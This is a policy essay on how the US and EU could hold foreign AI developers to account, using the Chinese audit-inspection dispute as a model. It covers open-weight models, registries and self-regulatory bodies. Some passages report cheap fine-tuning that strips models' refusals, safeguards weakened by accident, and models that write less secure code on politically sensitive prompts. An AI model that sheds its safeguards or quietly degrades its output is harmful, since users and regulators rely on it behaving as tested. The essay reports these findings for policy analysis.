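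The penalty falls on the auditor's client. If an auditor in Shanghai withholds its papers on Beijing's orders, the company it audits loses its American listing. The auditor faces no penalty under the Act, though it may lose business. This is hard on the company, which may have had no say. But the clients had far more to lose than the auditors and included some of the most important companies in China, so they were the best placed to persuade Beijing to change its position.

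### From the first finding to the first inspections

The PCAOB (2021) announced its first determinations on December 16, 2021. They covered 35 firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong, according to *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* (2022), a note by the law firm Linklaters. Only 15 of these firms were auditing companies listed in the United States, but the SEC had identified more than 160 such companies by the end of August 2022. The law firm Davis Polk put the companies' combined market value at about $1.5 trillion and calculated that trading bans could begin in 2024. By mid-December 2022 the SEC's list had 173 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and JD.com, which are named in China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records*.

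China began to make concessions in the spring of 2022. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) records that the PCAOB opened three investigations of Chinese and Hong Kong firms in March, and that the Chinese securities regulator started to help with its document requests in April. On August 12, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. On August 26, the PCAOB signed an agreement with the Chinese securities regulator and finance ministry. Beijing may have found it easier to sign once some of its most sensitive companies were leaving the exchange.

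The PCAOB had set three conditions for counting its access as complete. It had to have sole discretion to choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors had to be able to see unredacted work papers and keep copies as needed. They also had to be able to question anyone involved in an audit.

The PCAOB then tested whether China would keep to the agreement. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong between September and November, inspecting KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. They started with five audits and added three more as they learned about the firms' work, one of them because of something a firm disclosed on the first day. The PCAOB deliberately picked from the kinds of audit that China had previously kept closed, such as those of big state-owned enterprises.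 It also asked for two batches of documents to be sent out of Hong Kong, and both arrived on time. The South China Morning Post reported that China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

On December 15, 2022, the PCAOB voted to withdraw its determinations, which reset the count of years to zero. The SEC chair's *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China* (2022) cautioned that access would have to continue in 2023 and beyond.

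On December 29, Congress nevertheless cut the number of non-inspection years needed for a ban from three to two. Had China still been blocking inspections, a company that the SEC first identified in 2022 could have lost its listing in 2023 instead of 2024. The amendment also closed a possible gap in the original text, which required the authority blocking an inspection to be in the same jurisdiction as the audit office. The authority can now be in any foreign jurisdiction, so an order affecting a Hong Kong office counts whether it comes from Hong Kong or Beijing.

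### What the inspectors found

In its first reports, published in May 2023, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits it had inspected and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the client's accounts may still be correct. Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected in 2022, about 40% of the audits it reviewed had deficiencies of this kind. The eight audits are too few to show how good Chinese auditing is in general, and inspectors selected them partly for their risk. The PCAOB had said that the early findings resembled those from other first inspections around the world.

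Less public evidence has appeared since then than one might expect. Amuse on X's *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?*, an opinion newsletter very hostile to the PCAOB, counted only seven published reports on China-related firms in three years, with deficiency rates between 67% and 100%.

Penalties followed in November 2023, when the PCAOB fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million. PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms paid $7 million of that because staff had shared answers to internal training tests. In March 2024 the PCAOB sanctioned three partners of KPMG's Chinese firm. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports that Centurion ZD, a small Hong Kong firm, lost its registration, and that the firm and its only partner agreed to a $75,000 fine, over its work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies.

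These sums are modest for large accounting networks, but firms in China did pay them. They had a reason to pay, since a firm that loses its registration can no longer audit any company listed in the United States. The PCAOB can revoke a registration without seizing anything abroad, and it does so readily when no government is involved. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the revocations announced in November were the largest group in the PCAOB's history.

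### Inspections and the PCAOB in 2026

The agreement has lasted four years. The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no determinations in effect at the end of 2025. In October 2026 the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator and a vice minister of finance in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that this was the first visit to mainland China by a PCAOB chair since the agreement took effect, and that the American side insisted its standards there were no lower than elsewhere.

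US officials are less sure that China is complying with the deal. In February, SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that Chinese auditors would be "one of the main issues" for the PCAOB's new leadership, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reported that the new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the deal.

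In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC, but the measure failed in the Senate. The PCAOB's chair left that July, and three new leaders took their seats in February 2026. The new chair, Logothetis, wants inspectors to rely more on audit firms' own risk assessments and thinks this could let them cover more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, reported in August that the PCAOB would close the office that represents investors. It has also proposed dropping a rule that the largest auditors have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

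This matters for China because the count of years can't start until the PCAOB finds that someone is blocking its work. The SEC has to act on that finding, but the PCAOB judges how much obstruction amounts to a block. If the PCAOB wanted to avoid a crisis, it could overlook a few late documents.

### Which conditions hold for AI labs

The 2022 delisting threat worked on companies that had a lot to lose. Two large Chinese AI developers, Alibaba and Baidu, also have a lot to lose because their shares trade in the United States. Congress could copy the HFCAA and make a company's listing depend on whether American inspectors can examine its models. That would put real pressure on both companies, though less on Alibaba than in 2022 because it now also has a primary listing in Hong Kong. It would not affect Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek, which have no American listing. Moonshot could lose its American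 subscribers and its income from Amazon, but that loss would be small for China compared with $1.5 trillion of listed companies.

A trading ban would have cost American investors money, but it would also have cost the founders and managers of China's best-known companies, who had good reason to press Beijing for a deal. If Congress instead penalised American businesses for using an uninspected Chinese model, most of the complaints would come from companies such as Coinbase and Amazon and would go to Washington.

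Beijing's objection had kept the American regulator from inspecting Chinese audit firms. The firms had already agreed to cooperate when they registered, so inspections could go ahead at all of them once Beijing dropped its objection. The AI labs have made no such promise to an American body, so Moonshot might refuse to open its records even if Beijing allowed it. An agreement between the two governments on AI is possible, since the audit deal has survived four years of poor relations. But it would require more of China, because an audit file mostly describes what a company has already done, while a lab's training methods and unreleased models are secrets that its American rivals want.

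The PCAOB also already had standards for judging an audit. By 2022 it was working in more than 50 jurisdictions and could apply the same standards to Chinese audits. An AI regulator would have to decide what a complete inspection of a lab involves before it could find that a country was preventing one.

A similar law for AI would need a deadline of months. The first inspections began 21 months after Congress passed the HFCAA, and even the law's shortened deadline is two years. An audit firm will still be doing much the same work after two years, but a lab will have replaced its model several times by then. A deadline that short would leave less time for diplomacy and for American companies to move to other models.

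The trading ban had another advantage, because the SEC supervises the exchanges and brokers that would have to enforce it. A host such as Amazon could enforce a ban on a model it hosts, but nobody could do so when users download the weights.

Section 106's rule on relying on another firm's work may be easier to copy. Congress could let Amazon offer Kimi K3 only if Moonshot had agreed in writing to give the regulator its training and test records. Amazon would then have to get the agreement or drop the model, and the regulator would not need to find Moonshot. But Moonshot might be unable to hand over the records without Beijing's permission. Chinese audit firms signed similar consents when they registered, and could not honour them before 2022 because Beijing had not allowed it.

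## Models whose weights anyone can download

A market-access condition gives a regulator little leverage over a developer that publishes its weights, because the developer may have no customers in the country to lose, even if thousands of companies there use its model. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them, and the copies keep working whatever the developer or a regulator later decides. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Market-access conditions have the same limit, and the developer is no longer a chokepoint after publication.

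### American companies and Chinese weights

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen published the results on November 20. Airbnb, one of the companies, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that an assistant built on Qwen handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that another version summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls.

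IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them. If Congress required Alibaba to join an SRO before selling Qwen to Americans, the requirement would not cover Airbnb's use of Qwen, because Alibaba has never sold it to Airbnb.

The delivery company DoorDash hasn't paid a Chinese developer either. It has deployed 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 on computing and running costs for each. DoorDash thinks it could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one that is part of a larger system could take up to six months.

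Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a Moonshot model and sold it under its own name. The public found out only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

Nobody knows how common such cases are. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over the past year, but a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it. Spending figures don't help much because the weights are free.

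Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen found the models cheap, easy to customise and effective. The committees also accepted that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. A rule that blocked downloads but not Moonshot's own app could therefore make privacy worse.

### The gap between open and closed models

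The danger from a downloadable model depends partly on how far it trails the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on an index of capabilities. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, it was 64 days behind. By December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

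Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI has found an average gap of four months since January on its own index of general capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the gap in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. These comparisons use publicly available models. The leading labs also have unreleased models, so open-weight models trail the true frontier by more.

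A gap of this size gives a regulator some warning. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability in spring, a downloadable model will probably have it by winter. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American lab reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete exploits by itself at a comparable level. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 also turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes reached users.

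### What the EU asks of open-source developers

The AI Act applies to labs that give their weights away, since offering them for download in the EU counts as placing a model on the market. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats the developer who uploads the model as the provider, not the site that stores the files. A lab in Hangzhou can therefore have duties under the Act even if it has never had a European customer.

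The Act removes some of those duties for open-source models. Article 53(2) excuses the developer from writing technical documentation for the AI Office and from preparing documents for companies that build on the model. Article 54(6), which Mishcon de Reya reprints, excuses a foreign developer from appointing an authorised representative. The reason for these exemptions is that an open release already makes a model transparent. But published weights don't reveal the training data, so the developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data. The AI Office has to enforce these two duties against foreign developers without a local representative to write to.

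To qualify, the lab must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. Its licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research, forbid redistribution, or require a separate agreement once a product exceeds a certain number of users. It accepts proportionate safety restrictions and checks on who is downloading.

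The lab must not charge for the model, even indirectly by offering it only on a website that carries paid advertising. It can sell optional services alongside the free weights, so Moonshot's paid API wouldn't by itself end the exemption.

Chinese licensing may be moving away from these conditions. The House chairmen report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A lab that uses such a licence would lose the exemption in Europe. It would also have contracts with its largest users again, and a regulator could attach conditions to those contracts.

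The exemptions don't apply to a model with systemic risk, whose developer must meet every duty in Articles 53 to 55 however open the licence is. Some of these duties fit open weights badly. The developer has to reduce risks throughout the model's life, and the Commission can request a recall, but the developer can take down only its own download page, not the copies other people already have. It must also protect the model against theft, which achieves little once anyone can download it.

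### Developers that exclude the EU

A lab may try to avoid the AI Act altogether by forbidding use of its model in the EU. A company that then brings the model into the EU inside a product becomes the model's provider, as with the Korean lab and its customer in Singapore. For this to apply, the guidelines require the lab to have excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products.

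European regulators may find that company easier to reach than the lab, but the company would have to document how someone else trained the model and summarise data it has never seen. It can't do either honestly without the lab's help, so a careful company would have to choose another model.

It's less clear what a lab must do to exclude Europe. A clause in the licence might not be enough if people there can still download the weights. The guidelines also don't explain who, if anyone, is the provider when someone in Europe ignores the licence and downloads the weights for private use.

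A licence that forbids use in Europe can't count as open-source under the Act, because it restricts who may use the model. But a lab that has successfully excluded Europe doesn't need the open-source exemption, because it isn't the provider there.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro under the EU rules

Moonshot began selling API access to K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and promised to release the weights by November 4 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Suppose that customers in Germany could buy access from the first day.

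Moonshot's duties would have begun earlier than that. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. The Commission treats a developer's further training of its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, so K3.1 Pro would count as a new version of K3. If K3 was already available in the EU, Moonshot would have to update its existing documents and keep applying its copyright policy.

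The open-source exemptions could not have covered K3.1 Pro during its first 12 days, when users had to pay and couldn't download the weights. After November 4 they could apply, depending on the licence and on whether the model had systemic risk.

The systemic-risk threshold depends on how much computation Moonshot used. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of them for each token. If it used 60 billion at a time and trained on 30 trillion tokens, the same rule of thumb as for the Toronto lab gives:

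6 × (6 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP

On these assumed figures, K3 would be just over the 10^25 threshold, and the extra training for K3.1 Pro would add to the total. Moonshot would have to notify the Commission, appoint a representative, write the documentation and carry out the Article 55 tests, regardless of the model's licence. If the total were slightly below the threshold, the Commission could still designate the model because it performs almost as well as the best closed ones.

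Suppose instead that Moonshot had clearly excluded the EU, and that a software company in Bangalore built K3.1 Pro into an accounting program that it sold in Spain. The Bangalore company would be the model's provider. It would need its own representative in the EU and would have to describe to the AI Office the training that Moonshot had done.

Someone who alters the model would normally become a provider only above the Commission's one-third threshold, which here is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. (A company that can't estimate the original figure uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24.)

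Removing safeguards takes far less compute. According to Bot Mutiny, it cost about $4,400 to cut the rate at which Zhipu's newest model refused dangerous requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that money buys about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the threshold. The Commission could still argue that the alteration significantly changed the model's systemic risk, because the one-third test is only indicative. Otherwise, Moonshot would remain the only provider of a model that someone else had made dangerous.

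### Thomas's registry

The main American proposal puts the duty on the companies that use the weights. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, an article published in July, argues that foreign open-weight developers "have no incentive to comply" with American rules, so American deployers must take responsibility. (A deployer is a company that puts a model to use.)

The government agency supervising the AI SRO would keep a registry of open-weight models that had passed safety tests. It would test them at public expense, so 50 companies wouldn't each have to test the same model. If a model failed, someone could propose a fix and pay for a new test. Companies could deploy only registered models, and each would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned its copy to weaken the safeguards or increase dangerous capabilities. Fine-tuning means training a finished model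 a little further, usually for a particular task.

Like a chaperone in securities law, the deployer is a local firm that has duties because the foreign firm doesn't. But a chaperone works with the foreign broker and can refuse to book its trades, whereas a deployer such as Airbnb has no dealings with Alibaba over Qwen and can't make Alibaba do anything. Thomas would also have deployers of open weights answer to the agency rather than the SRO. A lab that only published weights wouldn't join the SRO or have to obey it.

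Thomas may underestimate some labs' incentives. Moonshot earns money when Amazon's customers use K3, so it might supply test results to get K3 on the registry. A lab that earned nothing in America would not have this incentive.

### A company that runs the weights itself

The registry would work best with companies like Airbnb and DoorDash. They have American offices and assets, they know which models they downloaded, and their executives would be reluctant to sign a false statement.

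But a company may not know which models are inside the software it buys. Cursor's customers couldn't have known to check the registry for Moonshot's model until someone discovered that Composer 2 was built on it. The House chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and the registry would probably need something like it. Anysphere would then have to disclose the Moonshot model, and its customers could check whether the agency had cleared it.

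A company can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless material, such as old customer-support chats. The company could truthfully attest that it did not fine-tune the model in order to weaken them, but its copy might still answer requests that the registered version refused. The agency could solve much of this problem by publishing a short safety test for companies to run after each round of fine-tuning.

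The agency would also need to work quickly. DoorDash alone uses 25 Chinese model families, and developers often release several sizes and versions of a model. If testing took two months, the best open-weight model a company could use would be about five months behind the closed frontier instead of three. Many companies would switch to closed American models rather than wait. If the agency removed a model from the registry, a company like DoorDash might need six months to replace it, so the agency would have to decide whether it was safe to leave the model in use for that long.

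### An individual user

Thomas accepts that the rules would cover companies better than individuals, but argues that companies account for most of the use and much of the risk.

The size of the largest models makes enforcement a little easier. If each of K3.1 Pro's roughly 3 trillion parameters takes up half a byte, the model needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has. Most people would have to rent machines to run it, and the government could require American cloud companies to check for unregistered models. But customers could still rent from a foreign company, and many smaller models run on a laptop.

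Companies may account for most use, but probably for much less of the risk of deliberate harm. Someone who wants a model for hacking won't consult a registry or sign an attestation, and may not be in the United States. The House chairmen cite reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks this autumn with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American registry would not stop a similar attack from abroad on American banks.

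The registry would do more about flaws in models that companies use in good faith. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A public test could reveal this flaw before a bank used the code in its systems.

### A model altered after clearance

The agency could record a fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights, for each model it cleared. A host could then confirm that its copy was identical to the one the agency tested. But any fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, whether it teaches the model Airbnb's refund policy or trains it to stop refusing harmful requests. For an altered copy, the agency would have to rely on the attestation or test the copy separately.

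Alterations also spread because, as the House Homeland Security Committee points out, people can adapt a model, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from. If the second company in such a chain weakened the safeguards, the fourth could truthfully attest that it had not done so itself.

Deciding what the original test should measure is harder. If the agency tests models as their developers released them, it could clear one whose safeguards anyone can remove for a few thousand dollars. If it removes the safeguards before testing, it will learn what an attacker could do with the model. But the most capable open-weight models, including American ones, might then fail, and American companies would lose access to them while attackers kept their copies.

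Some developers are trying to make the underlying model less dangerous. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. That reduction should last longer than a trained refusal, though an attacker with enough data and computing power might restore the ability. Other labs have done less. The nonprofit SaferAI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That model would fail even the easier test. The registry could thus reward labs that make their weights safer before publication, provided those labs care whether American companies use them.

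### Objections from open-source developers

Supporters of open weights object to restrictions in general. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) describes a July 24 letter, hosted by Microsoft, that more than 270 organisations had signed by early August. The signatories argue that downloadable models widen access to AI and give users more control over how they run it. A company with its own copy doesn't have to worry that the developer will raise the price or withdraw the model.

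SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which sells closed models, and Nvidia, which sells chips, also oppose the strictest option, a blanket ban.

Thomas's registry would let companies use any model that passed its tests, so it isn't a blanket ban. But a company would need the government's permission before deploying a new model, and a small developer might wait months for its first corporate user. Public funding removes the cost of testing but not the delay. The agency could exempt models below a computing threshold, as the EU does for some duties, which would spare most universities and small firms. The exemption would not help Amazon's Ergo or any other American model meant to compete with the Chinese ones.

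Regulating model weights also raises a constitutional objection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless. Thomas's proposal is easier to defend than a ban on publication because it regulates what companies do with a model and leaves researchers free to post and study the weights. Extending it to the sites that distribute weights would reach more individual users, but would also look much more like a restriction on publishing.

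## How an AI self-regulator could be given authority over foreign developers

Thomas's registry would need an act of Congress, as would any rule that kept a foreign lab's closed model from American customers until an industry body had tested it. As of December 2026, the United States has no such law or body. It has a voluntary agreement with six American companies, a pending bill that takes a different approach, and several proposals, most of which contain little about foreign labs.

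### American law in December 2026

On September 29, President Trump and executives of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, to have an internal team and then an outside auditor check this monitoring, and to put a committee of independent directors in charge of the arrangement.

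The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding and its text says lawmakers might eventually turn it into law. Companies that never signed can sell to Americans on the same terms as before, so Moonshot and Mistral lose nothing by staying out. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not name any members.

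An executive order of June 2 had already led to a federal review of frontier models, which is also voluntary. The government kept the review's framework confidential, and in September the advocacy group ARI (2026) published a joint letter asking Trump to release it.

No federal statute creates an AI self-regulatory organization, and nobody in Congress seems to have introduced a bill that would. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

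The closest proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page, still listed it in September as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would put a Commerce Department official in charge. Any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to publish a report on the model's risks by the time it released the model. Larger developers would also have to register, pay a fee and be audited every year. The largest would have to hire a licensed verifier that had shown it was independent of the AI industry, whereas the industry pays for an SRO and helps to run it.

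On paper, the bill would apply to foreign labs, because it covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained such a model. A large lab would have to list its American offices and name a contact person, but that person could be based in Hangzhou. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that disobeyed could face fines of up to $10 million a day. The summary includes no duty for companies that host models. A lab that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. If the lab had no American assets, the Justice Department would have as much trouble collecting that money as the European Commission would have collecting from a lab with no assets in the EU.

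### What the proposals would require of foreign labs

The most discussed proposal is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He calls for an American standards body modelled on FINRA that would test frontier models for hacking, biological and other serious risks. At first, labs would share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis writes that this "could apply to Frontier-class models no matter their country of origin", whether open or closed. The requirement applies to the model, so a foreign lab's model would have to pass even if the lab never joined the body.

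Labs that take part in the voluntary phase might lose some of their lead over labs that don't. If American labs had held their models back for the full 30 days while Moonshot skipped the review, they would have given up almost half of their 64-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published a month before Hassabis's essay, proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The FARO would check labs' safety and security practices before they launched frontier models "on the U.S. market". Companies would become members "if they have developed a frontier model". Taken literally, that would make Moonshot a member even if it had no American users. Google was probably thinking of American labs, since its plan for the FARO never discusses foreign ones. The plan mentions other countries only in hoping that their governments will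 sign agreements to automatically recognize the FARO's verification of a model.

Thomas attributes more to Google than Google wrote. In the July article, Thomas says Google agrees that an SRO's rules must cover foreign models, and credits it with a system in which each country tests its own firms' models and accepts the others' approvals. Google's standards would apply to models "deployed on the U.S. market", which could include foreign ones. But the only recognition Google describes is foreign recognition of American approvals. "Reciprocity" normally implies recognition in both directions, and Google may have meant that, but its paper doesn't commit the United States to accepting anyone else's tests.

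Thomas's own plan is much more explicit. In April, Thomas had wanted a board seat for each member. By July, member developers would elect the industry's share of the board, and foreign firms would have to obey the rules without votes or seats. Congress would also forbid cloud hosts, resellers and deployers to offer a foreign closed model unless the SRO had certified the version they offered in the United States. (Open weights would go through the registry.)

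Thomas accepts that this needs legislation. Until then, the president could start a voluntary SRO under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor agreements among competing companies. Federal agencies could then buy only from developers that followed the SRO's standards. That might persuade Mistral, or the Canadian lab Cohere, to comply in the hope of winning government contracts. It would have little effect on Moonshot, which is unlikely to sell to the American government anyway.

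The Treasury also has a plan, but few details are public. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes a regulator modelled on FINRA that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it in July. Officials sped up their work on AI rules after Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off a fall in AI shares, but the report gives no indication of how the regulator would treat Moonshot or any other foreign lab.

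Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes a proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for a US-led international forum that would certify both countries and companies. The forum, comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would use access to frontier models and to markets as leverage. A lab's access to the American market could then depend on its government's conduct, as a Chinese company's New York listing does under the HFCAA. The threat to withhold American models is credible because the United States briefly blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models in June. That threat would worry South Korea or France more than China, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China.

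On September 15, OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Without a statute, that body could bind only companies that chose to join.

Several of these plans use a compute threshold that could be too high. Google, Thomas and the FRONTIER Act all start from 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. On the same assumptions as in the EU example, Kimi K3's main training run took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the American figure. An SRO could therefore start with a rule that didn't cover the model that had alarmed Washington. Google and Thomas both want to replace the threshold with a capability test, and Hassabis would use benchmarks from the start. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department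 raise the threshold but not lower it.

### Why the trigger should be service inside the United States

American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. The leading modern case is *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Australian investors who had bought shares in an Australian bank on an Australian exchange sued in New York, alleging that the bank's mortgage subsidiary in Florida had falsified figures that inflated the share price. The Supreme Court ruled against them because it found no clear sign that the anti-fraud section of the Securities Exchange Act applied abroad. It also held that the section was concerned with purchases and sales of securities. These purchases had happened in Australia, so the alleged deception in Florida did not make the case a domestic one.

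The same reasoning helps a regulator whose statute focuses on domestic conduct. Suppose Congress forbids anyone to supply an untested frontier model to users in the United States. When Moonshot sells a subscription to a designer in Denver, it supplies the model in Denver, and a court can apply the ban without extending American law to China. Moonshot would do the testing and record-keeping in Beijing, but the law would require them only as a condition of the sale. Congress regulates foreign medicines in much the same way.

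Google's membership test is hard to reconcile with the presumption against extraterritoriality, because the test depends on developing a model, which a Chinese lab does in China. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without registering. A court could readily apply the ban on deployment to Moonshot's American sales, but might well refuse to apply the ban on development to a training run in China. The bill's reference to "foreign commerce" probably wouldn't change that, since the Supreme Court held in *Morrison* that such a general reference is not enough to overcome the presumption.

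The presumption governs how courts read statutes and does not limit what Congress may enact. Within a month of *Morrison*, Congress passed a provision meant to let the SEC and the Justice Department pursue some frauds involving foreign transactions. Section 106 of Sarbanes-Oxley also expressly covers foreign audit firms. An AI statute could apply to any lab that serves American users and state that the lab's duties include tests and records abroad.

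Congress would also have to decide how much service to American users should trigger the licence requirement. A lab in Lyon shouldn't need an American licence just because one customer used its model while in Chicago. Congress could set thresholds for revenue and daily users, as Korea does, though a very dangerous model might cause harm even with few users.

### Compulsory membership

Under a membership rule like FINRA's, a lab could serve American users with a frontier model only if it belonged to the SRO. The lab itself would sign the membership agreement, pay dues, submit its models for testing and admit examiners. The SRO could fine it or, as a last resort, expel it from the American market.

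Thomas calls full membership for foreign firms "untenable", mostly for security reasons. Tests for cyber and biological weapons involve classified information, and foreign nationals can't get clearance to see it. Thomas also thinks Congress wouldn't let a Chinese firm vote on American rules or test the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

This is a good reason to keep foreign labs' staff out of the testing rooms, but a weaker one to keep the labs out of the SRO, because a lab doesn't need a clearance to hand over its model and hear the result. Hassabis wants the body eventually to write tests that no lab has seen, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Anthropic's engineers wouldn't see those tests either. The SRO could leave the classified work to its own cleared employees, as Google suggests, and a foreign member could still vote on fees, audit schedules and incident reports.

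Some foreign-owned companies already do classified work in America. The American subsidiary of BAE Systems, the British arms manufacturer, does so under an agreement that limits what its parent can see. A similar agreement might work for an American subsidiary of Mistral or Cohere, but it's very hard to imagine one for Moonshot.

Secret tests would be harder on a Chinese lab that failed one than on an American lab. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) proposes three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the lab, and classified details of what the model can do. An American lab could use the confidential findings to fix its model. The SRO would hesitate to tell a Chinese lab much, because an explanation of how its model had helped to break into a power grid would be useful to Chinese intelligence. The lab might therefore learn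 only that it had failed, and would suspect a commercial motive. It should at least be able to appeal to a judge who could see the classified evidence, and have an American lawyer with a security clearance argue its case.

The main weakness of compulsory membership is that members get votes, and Congress probably won't give votes to foreign labs that join in their own names. The labs could instead join through American subsidiaries, as many foreign brokers have done with FINRA. The SRO could easily fine a subsidiary, but the subsidiary may have no control over how its parent trains models, so the membership agreement would have to bind the parent as well.

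### Rules without membership

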